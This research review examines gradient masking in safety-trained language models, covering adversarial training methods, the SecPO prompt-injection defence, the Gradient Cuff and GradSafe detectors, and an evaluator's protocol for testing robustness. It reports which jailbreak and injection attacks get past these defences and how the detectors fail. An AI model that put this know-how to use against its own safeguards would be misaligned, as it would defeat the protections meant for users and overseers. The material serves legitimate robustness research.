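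Continuous adversarial training (CAT) takes less compute than training on text attacks because it perturbs the embeddings. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations inside the network, so its inner attack does not depend on the gradient through the earlier layers, but it doesn't test whether a real prompt could produce those activations. MixAT combines text attacks with embedding attacks.

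Hu and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful requests and several replies per attack. Two of their attacks differ greatly from those used in CAT and LAT. Best-of-N tries many random alterations of a prompt. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would plausibly come before a given harmful reply.

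| Training method | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Inpainting prompts, no inner attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Inpainting prompts with CAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The rows for CAT, LAT and MixAT look like gradient masking, since GCG almost always fails and an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients usually succeeds. But CAT probably does more than mask gradients, because it also reduced the success rate of Best-of-N, another attack that doesn't use them, from 99% to zero.

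Hu and colleagues instead blame the training set for containing too few kinds of prompt. They argue that the inner attack handles changes close to each training prompt. Their experiments support this explanation. Increasing the number of Inpainting prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, with the same kind of inner attack, reduced Inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. At equal levels of helpfulness, the model resisted 78% of Inpainting attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective.

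The model trained on Inpainting prompts with no inner attack was trained without input gradients, so it could not have learned to produce misleading gradients. It still failed against Best-of-N 88% of the time. Poor generalisation alone can therefore produce a large gap between the success rates of familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

The last row of the table combines both kinds of training, a method that Hu and colleagues call distributional adversarial training. The model trained on prompts of the same type as those behind its 32% result, so its low rates under GCG and Best-of-N are better evidence of generalisation. Compared with ordinary training, the method also reduced compliance with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 66% to 46%, as CAT alone did.

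Results from Zhang and colleagues also count against strong masking. They trained a version of Zephyr-7B with CAT and tested it on 40 requests. GCG succeeded on nine (22.5%) and AutoDAN, which doesn't use gradients, on one (2.5%). GCG's trial stage could account for some of its advantage, but a model defended mainly by masked gradients should have resisted GCG better than AutoDAN.

### The theory of continuous adversarial training

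An embedding attack produces vectors that don't correspond to any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should help against typed prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove a result for a much simpler model. Each prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear regression problem and one unanswered case. The model multiplies every example by an embedding matrix and passes the embedded examples to a single attention layer without a softmax.

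During training, the adversary may move each embedded example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker changes the last $M$ examples before the embedding step, each by up to $\rho$. Fu and Wang show that the expected worst-case error $R$ satisfies

$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. With these values held constant, a larger training radius $\varepsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so practice against embedding attacks gives a better guarantee against input attacks.

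The theorem avoids the feedback problem because Fu and Wang don't train with an attack that could fail. They replace the inner maximum with a formula that is never smaller than the true worst case, and train on that instead. The result supports the transfer from embeddings to inputs, assuming that training controls the worst case. Masking would prevent that control in a real model.

Another weakness of the bound is that training can also change the singular values. If $\varepsilon$ and every $\sigma_i$ double, the first term stays the same. Training can also multiply the simplified model's embeddings by ten and divide a later matrix by 100 without changing its predictions, but an embedding perturbation of fixed length then has a tenth of its former effect. An attacker who changes the original inputs is no worse off, because the larger embedding matrix magnifies those changes too. Training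 could therefore defeat the inner attack without making the model safer, even though every gradient is accurate. Whether training would produce this scaling depends on the initial weights. Fu and Wang propose penalizing the variance of the singular values, which would discourage such scaling because it increases the variance.

They also ran CAT on six language models and tested them with six text attacks. The table gives success rates before and after training for GCG and for BEAST, which doesn't use gradients. It also shows how often a judge preferred the model's ordinary answers to those of an older model, after adjusting for length.

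| Model | GCG | BEAST | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 81.8% → 14.4% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 65.8% → 5.0% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 71.6% → 21.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 18.2% → 17.2% | 86.7% → 67.5% |

BEAST's success rate fell about as much as GCG's in the first three models, which is good evidence that embedding training can carry over to text and does more than disable gradients. Only Llama-2 shows the pattern masking would produce, with a large fall for GCG and almost none for BEAST, but BEAST had little success against that model to begin with.

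Vicuna and Mistral became much worse at ordinary tasks (last column), which weakens the case because a model that writes poor answers may also write fewer harmful ones. Qwen2.5 is the most convincing example because it kept most of its quality. Fu and Wang fixed the radius at 0.05 in these tests, so the results don't show whether a larger radius gives more protection, which is the theorem's main prediction.

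### SecPO

Chen and colleagues tried using attacks on embeddings to train a model against prompt injection, but abandoned the approach. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on examples that already contained an injected instruction in text, and added ten adjustable vectors to each example. These vectors started as the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". The attack adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the model to ignore it.

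Testing three positions for the vectors gave six configurations. The table compares their attack success rates on six fixed text templates and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Position of the vectors | Attack success, 5 steps | Attack success, 10 steps | MMLU-Pro, 5 steps | MMLU-Pro, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps in the injection | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
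| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

Training on the text injections alone gave an attack success rate of 1.8% and an MMLU-Pro score of 46.7%, and none of the six configurations improved on that. The templates almost never worked against the text-trained model, which left little room for improvement, so this result doesn't show that embedding robustness fails to carry over to text. The templates were also a poor guide to stronger attacks, since three attacks that adapt to the model succeeded against the same text-trained model between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. Nobody reports testing the six configurations against those attacks.

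The AdamW optimiser moves each number by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient, so shrunken gradients would not have stopped the inner attack unless they were extremely small. But with a learning rate of 0.0005, ten steps move each number by only about 0.005. This moves a vector of 4,096 numbers by about 0.32, whereas a token embedding whose entries have a root-mean-square size of 0.02 has a length of 1.28. The inner attack may therefore have been too short to prepare the model for changes to whole words.

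Doubling the number of steps reduced the attack success rate in every position, which suggests that the inner attack was not failing completely. But the model also followed legitimate instructions less well, so it may simply have become worse at following any instructions.

Their main method uses no input gradients. For each training example, a language model writes injections, a second one scores the results, and the search keeps the best of 240 attempts. This search is called PAIR. Chen and colleagues also changed the training loss. Let $D(x)$ be the log-probability of the safe reply to an input $x$ minus that of the reply that follows the injection. The SecPO loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, with

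$$m = \beta\,\big[D_\theta(x_{\text{inj}}) - D_0(x_{\text{clean}})\big] .$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant, $D_\theta$ comes from the model being trained, $D_0$ comes from the undefended model, and $x_{\text{inj}}$ and $x_{\text{clean}}$ are the input with and without the injection. Ordinary DPO uses $x_{\text{inj}}$ in both terms, so it compares the model being trained with one that obeys injections.

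DPO can stop learning too soon because its weight gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which approaches 0 when $m$ is large. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the injection lowers $D_0$ by 40. When DPO's $m$ reaches 4, its factor is 0.018. SecPO's $m$ for the same weights is 0, so its factor is 0.5 and the example has about 28 times as much influence on the weights. This saturation occurs in the outer step, where the weights are updated, and doesn't affect an attacker's input gradient.

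The table shows success rates for three attacks that Chen and colleagues did not use in training. Genetic and TAP had up to 800 attempts per task. PISmith trained a separate attacker for each model by reinforcement learning and then had ten attempts.

| Model and attack | DPO, template injections | DPO, optimised injections | SecPO, optimised injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
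| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Qwen trained on injections that the search had already found against Llama, so its weights could not influence the attacks in its training, and the feedback problem cannot explain its improvement. Qwen could still have learned to resist only a narrow style of injection, but the results on new attacks make that less likely. TAP and Genetic resemble PAIR in using a language model to rewrite injections in response to feedback, but PISmith differs more from PAIR.

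The improvement carried over to tool-use tasks. On 80 such tasks, the Genetic attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO version of Qwen and 78.8% of the time against the version trained with DPO on template injections. The attacks that still worked often presented the injected action as a necessary step in the user's task.

None of these three attacks follows the defended model's input gradients, so the results are weak evidence about whether SecPO masks those gradients. GCG succeeded against the SecPO version of Llama 5.8% of the time, less often than the other attacks. Masking could contribute to that lower rate, but so could GCG's restriction to an optimised suffix.

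### Gradient Cuff

Some detectors treat an unusual gradient as a sign of an attack. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) defines refusal loss as the probability that the model does *not* refuse, and estimates it as the share of ten sampled replies that contain no stock refusal phrase. If more than half of the replies contain such a phrase, the detector rejects the prompt. Otherwise, it estimates the length of the loss's gradient and rejects the prompt if it exceeds a threshold.

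The estimate uses finite changes. The detector draws ten random vectors $u_i$, adds $\mu u_i$ to the embedding of every token in the prompt, and samples ten replies each time. With $f$ for the estimated loss, it computes

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i, \qquad \mu = 0.02 .$$

In a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, each change has a length of about 1.28 per token, as long as the token embedding in the earlier example. Changes this size are far too large to measure a derivative at a point, but a small flat region around the prompt would not defeat the detector. The detector could still miss a narrow weakness, because a random vector moves each token only slightly in any one direction.

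A bigger problem is sampling noise. With ten replies, $f$ can change only in steps of 0.1, and a single different reply adds a vector of length about 320 to $g$. If a model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the perturbations make no difference, the true gradient is zero, but chance differences between the samples give $g$ a typical length of about 2,070. For a prompt that the model always answers, $g$ is exactly zero. The detector may therefore work partly by recognising prompts that the model refuses only some of the time. Repeating the calculation without moving the embeddings would show how much of the detector's signal comes from this noise.

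The second step helps in either case. On Vicuna-7B, it raised the average refusal rate for six kinds of jailbreak from 29.6% to 74.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.8% to 3.4%. On Llama-2-7B, it raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks from 69.8% to 88.3%.

Hu, Chen and Ho then adapted three attacks, PAIR, GCG and TAP, to the detector. On Vicuna, the refusal rate for PAIR fell from 69.4% to 35.6%, while the rate for GCG barely changed, from 89.2% to 88.0%. The GCG result is weaker evidence of robustness because the detector's score depends on sampled replies and a list of phrases, so it has no exact gradient for GCG to follow. PAIR and TAP need only replies. On Vicuna, the adapted version of PAIR got past the detector about twice as often, but adapting TAP made almost no difference.

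### Detectors that use weight gradients

GradSafe, a detector that Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) examine in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, uses gradients with respect to the model's weights. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure", computes the weight gradient of the loss on that reply, and compares its direction with an average direction $g_{\text{unsafe}}$ from known harmful prompts:

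$$S(x) = \cos\!\big(\nabla_{\theta_S} L(x, \text{“Sure”}),\; g_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Here $\theta_S$ is a selected set of weights that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. A higher score means the prompt looks more harmful.

Masked input gradients need not affect this score. In the invented gate example, the logit margin contains a constant of 12, which would be a weight in a real network. The margin's derivative is 1 with respect to that weight and −0.00031 with respect to the input. When the model refuses, the loss on "Sure" also has a large gradient at the output, and the cosine ignores the gradient's length.

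GradSafe can fail for other reasons. Sheta and colleagues applied it to conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by scoring the user's messages in groups and keeping the highest score. They measured AUC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation (0.5 is chance). With groups of three messages, the AUC for 537 human-written jailbreaks was 0.98 against artificial harmless conversations but 0.76 against real ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial harmless conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

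Scoring each message separately gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for scoring the whole conversation at once. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful one. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, scoring the whole conversation worked best, though every setting was close to chance.

The detector did even worse on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually leads the model towards harmful content. On 149 successful attacks, its AUC was 0.50 when it scored single messages and 0.31 when it scored groups of three, where it usually rated the attacks as safer than real harmless conversations.

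The Crescendo attacks were not aimed at lowering GradSafe's score, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the gradients were wrong. The harmful content usually appeared in the model's replies, which the detector does not take as input. An accurate gradient of the user's messages may contain too little information to identify the attack. Showing that an attacker can mask this detector's gradient would require optimising prompts to lower the score while checking that they still produce harmful replies. Sheta and colleagues did not do this in their study.

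## How to test a safety-trained model for gradient masking

An evaluator who has a safety-trained model's weights, and preferably those of its base version, can test for gradient masking in six steps, starting with the checks that need the least compute. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) inspect a classifier's gradients on ten inputs before running the full attack, because there is little point in running it with useless gradients. The evaluator should use the same prompts, positions for added tokens and judge of harm in every step.

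### 1. Measure the gradients

For each harmful prompt, the evaluator computes the lengths of three gradients with respect to the embeddings: those of the refusal loss, the affirmative-target loss and the logit margin. The evaluator then repeats the calculation in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

If refusal and compliance each depend on one token, and those two tokens have nearly all the probability, the gradient lengths of the margin, the refusal loss and the affirmative-target loss should be related. For example, if the margin's gradient has a length of 5 and the compliant token has a probability of 0.001%, the refusal loss should have a gradient of length 0.00005 and the affirmative-target loss one of nearly 5. If the measured lengths match these predictions, the softmax explains why the refusal loss is flat, and a different loss will fix it. If the refusal gradient is exactly zero in 16-bit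 arithmetic but 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding is the likely cause.

If the margin's gradient is also tiny, the model may have a saturated component further back, or it may be robust. Gradient length alone isn't enough to tell which, because a masked network can have longer gradients than a robust one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports an average length of 0.020 for a fairly robust image classifier trained on multi-step attacks, and 0.397 for a masked one that had suffered catastrophic overfitting.

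### 2. Compare predicted and actual changes

The evaluator then moves the embeddings a distance $r$ in some direction $v$ of length 1 and compares the fall in the margin with the gradient's prediction:

$$R_v(r) = \frac{m(x) - m(x+rv)}{r\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|}.$$

The denominator is the largest fall that the gradient predicts for any move of length $r$. When $v$ points straight down the gradient, $R_v(r)$ should be very close to 1 at small distances. If it isn't, there is probably a bug or a rounding problem. The ratio $M(r)$, proposed earlier for comparing base and safety-trained models, is at least as large as $R_v(r)$ in every direction, so each measurement of $R_v(r)$ is a lower bound on $M(r)$.

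Gradient and random directions are the obvious ones to try, but they can both miss a nearby flip. Suppose the margin is

$$m = 12 - 2a - 150b^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are distances along two perpendicular directions. The gradient at the start has a length of 2 and points entirely along $a$.

| Distance | Predicted fall | Fall along $a$ (the gradient) | Fall along $b$ | Ratio along $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
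| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 22.5 |

The output flips at about 0.283 along $b$. Along the gradient the ratio is 1 at every distance, and moving 0.3 in a typical random direction in 4,096 dimensions changes the margin by only about 0.01. An evaluator who tried only the gradient and random directions would conclude that the gradient was accurate and the model robust. Directions that lead from refused prompts to known jailbreaks are therefore worth adding. Ordinary filler tokens in the refused prompt can keep the lengths equal.

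Pintor and colleagues use random directions to detect a loss so noisy that its gradient is uninformative. They sample 100 points within 0.001 of the input and raise a warning if the loss differs from its original value by more than 10% on average. This test would give false warnings on a refusal loss, because the loss is so close to zero when the model is confident that even a harmless fluctuation can change it by 20%. The logit margin or the affirmative-target loss would be a better choice.

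*Measuring the False Sense of Security* tries several related metrics on image classifiers. One is the linearisation error, the gap between the predicted and actual logit after a perturbation, divided by the actual logit. Another is the cosine similarity between the perturbations found by a single-step and a multi-step attack, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. A third is the cosine similarity between successive perturbations within a multi-step attack. The paper recommends the two cosine metrics, which most closely tracked the gap between a network's accuracy under single-step attacks and its accuracy under stronger ones.

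| Classifier | Cosine similarity | Linearisation error | Accuracy, single-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.06 | 3.9 | 43% | 0% |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.4 | 35% | 27.5% |
| Single-step training, after catastrophic overfitting | 0.07 | 3.4 | 73% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 0.48 | 2.0 | 71.5% | 39% |

(All figures are for a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack is the set of attacks that Croce and Hein developed.)

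The metrics separate the robust network from the masked one, but the undefended network scores almost the same as the masked one. A bad score therefore means that the loss is strongly curved, but a defence may not be the cause. For a language model, the natural baseline is the base version's score.

A good score can also be misleading. In the invented example, single-step and multi-step attacks that start exactly at the prompt would both move along $a$ and have a cosine similarity of 1, but both would miss the flip. The metrics also vary with a network's architecture, according to the paper, which is a rough preprint with some drafting notes still in the text.

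### 3. Remove the size limit

The evaluator now runs an embedding-space attack that leaves the harmful request intact and adds vectors that can move any distance. If the attack fails, it is probably broken, since Schwinn and Geisler succeeded every time without tuning their attack's settings, whether or not the model had circuit breakers. Because the attack succeeds so reliably, its success is very weak evidence about whether typed prompts would work. The judge should check that the reply answers the original request, because vectors that can move anywhere may lead the model to answer a different one.

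Two studies of image classifiers illustrate why the evaluator should suspect a weak attack first when a defence survives. Pintor and colleagues attacked six published defences with no limit on how much the image could change, and every defence survived on at least two of ten images. One defence, a 2019 method that trains on extra unlabelled images, survived on three or four, depending on the loss. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tested the same method with a plain multi-step attack that never pulled the image back towards the original, and accuracy fell to zero.

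A failure here is a reason to repair the attack, but it doesn't show that the model masks gradients, because no one has proved that suitable vectors exist for every language model and request. Running the same code on the base model or another chat model is a quick way to check for bugs.

### 4. Vary the attack

A poor choice of loss, starting point, step size, number of steps or number of restarts can make an attack fail. It helps to change these settings one at a time before combining the best ones. Pintor and colleagues repaired several published tests this way.

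| Defence | Problem with the original attack | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Softmax made the gradient zero | 95% | 1% |
| Ensemble of varied networks | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Classifier with a detector | Tiny gradients made tiny steps | 77% | 1% |
| Network with a deliberately jagged loss | Noisy gradients; discarded successes | 67% | 9% |

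No single loss gave the strongest attack on every defense. With cross-entropy, an attack that tunes its own step size left accuracy at 99% for defensive distillation and 3% for the classifier with a detector. With a loss based on differences between logits, the same attack left accuracy at 0% for defensive distillation and 68% for the classifier with a detector.

The discarded successes came from a programming error that Pintor and colleagues also found in four widely used attack libraries. The attack returned its last image even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A language-model attack can miss successes in the same way, because the prompt at step 17 may get a harmful reply even if the prompt at step 500 gets a refusal. The evaluator should generate replies at the same regular intervals for both the safety-trained model and the base model, so that the attack has an equal number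 of chances to succeed on each.

Pintor and colleagues check whether an attack has stopped too soon by measuring how much of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps. They call the attack unfinished if the share is 1% or more. GCG can go many steps without progress and then improve suddenly, so a window longer than ten steps would be safer for it.

Random restarts help when the gradient at the starting point is misleading. In the invented example, the slope along $b$ is zero at the prompt, but it is typically about 0.5 after a random move of length 0.1. From there, an attack that recomputes the gradient after each step of 0.05 reaches the flip in about seven steps.

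Restarts also reduce the role of luck. Another experiment in *ADAPT* used GCG to search for prompts that activate internal features of Gemma 2 2B, with three runs from each of two starting prompts. Runs from the same prompt typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. A starting prompt written by the model did better than one made of random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Because results vary this much, a single failed run is very weak evidence that the model is robust.

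### 5. Compare with searches that ignore the gradient

The fairest comparison is between GCG and a version of it that picks replacement tokens at random, as Hofer and colleagues did. The two are easy to match on computation. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover a model's input from its output, used GCG with 700 iterations of 700 candidates each and counted about 490,700 forward passes. Each iteration needed only one gradient, so if a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, dropping the gradient saves less than 1% of the total.

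If random proposals do as well as the gradient, the gradient is not helping, but that could be because whole tokens are too far apart for it to predict the effect of swapping them. *Faster-GCG* (2024) measured how well the gradient's ranking of tokens agreed with their ranking by actual loss, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement was 0.044, and it rose to 0.285 when the method penalised tokens whose embeddings were far from the current one.

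*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in a search for pairs of tokens with a given similarity inside a model. The tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably reduce the loss. The researchers suspected that the steps were too large, so when an iteration made too little progress, they rejected it and limited the search to tokens with smaller gradients.

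We would expect both findings if the gradient is correct nearby but the replacement tokens are too far away. The findings don't rule out masking, since the gradient of the saturated gate described earlier is also correct nearby. The evaluator should repeat the measurement on the base model, as with the one-token test proposed earlier.

Comparisons with a different gradient-free attack need more care, because such an attack will win fairly often even when no defence is involved. *ADAPT* compared GCG with BEAST on 486 features of a model that nobody had trained to resist this search. BEAST did better on 43.6% of them, and the two attacks tended to fail on different features. RobustBench, a public ranking of image defences, does flag an evaluation as possibly flawed if a random-search attack beats all the gradient attacks. But Pintor and colleagues point out that the absence of a flag proves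 little, because random search is slow and may fail too.

The evaluator should also try adversarial inputs found by attacking the base model or a closely related model, first unchanged and then as starting points for a new attack. If one succeeds within the limits that applied to the failed attack, the earlier failure was not due to robustness.

### 6. Plant a known weakness

All these comparisons have the same gap: if every attack fails, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, close it for image classifiers by altering the network so that a successful attack must exist. Their binarisation test works on one image at a time:

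1. Draw random images well inside the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the network except for its last layer, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner images, including the original, from those at the limit. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because very large or small logits can stop an attack.
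5. Run the original attack on the altered network, and a random attack with about the same number of tries.

Every image sampled at the limit of the budget is now a successful adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one nearly every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing success rate at 95%.

They applied the test to 13 published defences that they or others had since broken. In 11 cases the original attack failed the test. One of those attacks scored only 4%, because its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100%, and the defence's measured accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

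The other two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the network had predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The altered network makes no mistakes on the original images, which hid the error. In the other, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four improved attacks broke their defences but still failed the test, so an unreliable attack can still be useful.

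Researchers can adjust the test's difficulty, for example by training on more inner images. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that the random attack does much worse. Because this procedure can make the test easy enough for a weak attack to pass, the random attack's success rate matters as much as the score of the attack being evaluated.

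For defences with a detector, the test has two versions. The attack must find a planted input that the detector accepts in the first version and one that it rejects in the second. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of them. The same pair of tests would suit a language model with a separate filter.

The test would carry over most easily to embedding-space attacks. The evaluator could perturb the embeddings instead of the pixels and train a linear "refuse or comply" layer on the model's last hidden state at the point where the reply begins. Text attacks would be harder to test this way. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs can separate almost any 4,097 points however they are labelled, so it could learn to output "comply" for one exact 20-token suffix and nothing else. An attack could find that suffix only by luck. The evaluator would have to plant a large family of related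 suffixes, so that getting some of the tokens right improves the score, and try random suffixes to measure how hard the planted ones are to find.

A new last layer also tests only one decision, not a whole reply. To test a whole reply, the evaluator could fine-tune a copy of the model to print a harmless phrase when the prompt contains a planted suffix. But fine-tuning changes the inner layers and perhaps their gradients, so the evaluator would need to repeat the earlier measurements on the copy.

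It is simpler to test an attack on weaknesses the model already has, as Carlini and colleagues did on GPT-2, using brute force to find them. For SecAlign on Llama-3-8B, the universal 20-token suffix that Yang and colleagues found would work. Ordinary GCG has in effect already failed that test.

### The 2018 checklist

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients, all of which are results that shouldn't occur if a gradient attack is working properly:

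- a single-step attack does better than a multi-step one;
- an attack without access to the network does better than one with full access;
- an attack with no size limit succeeds less than 100% of the time;
- random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds successful inputs where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. In its developers' tests, it showed none of the five signs.

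On a 100-class set of photographs, an adversarially trained network was 50.9% accurate under a ten-step attack with a budget of 4/255. Adding one version of the noise raised accuracy to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient over 25 samples of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the checklist, though they expect that it will still miss some cases.

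Feature Scatter shows that the problem isn't limited to random defences. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* reports that the defence's accuracy at 8/255 was 67.5% under a multi-step attack and 67% under a black-box one, and that it fell to zero when the perturbation size was unlimited. AutoAttack reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 39%, even though those other figures looked healthy.

The signs are less reliable for language models. A black-box attack may beat a gradient-based one because it can rewrite whole passages, even if gradients aren't masked. The last sign, that success doesn't rise with the attacker's budget, applies only if the attacker may use *up to* a given number of tokens. An image attacker with a larger budget can still make every smaller change, but an attacker who must use exactly 25 tokens can't reproduce a 20-token suffix.

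### Reading the results together

| Pattern of results | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The refusal loss has a tiny gradient and the margin does not; changing the loss restores the attack | Masking by the softmax |
| The margin falls far more than predicted towards known jailbreaks, much more so than in the base model; gradient attacks miss planted weaknesses that other searches find | Masking inside the network |
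| Small-budget embedding attacks work; the gradient ranks whole tokens equally badly in the base and safety-trained models | Token-replacement error |
| The attack reaches its target text but the reply is harmless, or harmful replies appear while the loss hardly moves | Wrong objective |
| Gradient, gradient-free and transferred attacks all fail up to a stated size, but find planted weaknesses of that size | Genuine robustness up to that size, though not proof of it |
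| Every attack fails, including on planted weaknesses | No verdict |
| A gradient-free attack wins with a larger budget or more freedom to edit the prompt | No verdict on masking |

More than one explanation can hold for the same model. For instance, a model may have a flat refusal loss and still be robust to small changes after the evaluator corrects the loss.

### With query access only

Someone who can only send prompts can't compute input gradients, so they can't tell whether the gradients are masked. They can still disprove a claim of robustness with random search, attacks written by another language model, or inputs found by attacking related open models.

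If the service returns log-probabilities, the evaluator can also track the logit margin as tokens change. Measuring every single-token replacement in a 20-token suffix would take 640,000 queries with a vocabulary of 32,000, so the evaluator would have to sample replacements. A margin that hardly moves and then drops suddenly would explain why searches stall, but it wouldn't reveal the gradient in embedding space.

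If the service returns only text, repeated sampling can reveal changes that a single reply would not show. About 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliant reply when the model complies 1% of the time. To test further, the evaluator would need the developer to run the first six steps and publish the gradient lengths, the ratios at each distance and the planted-weakness scores.
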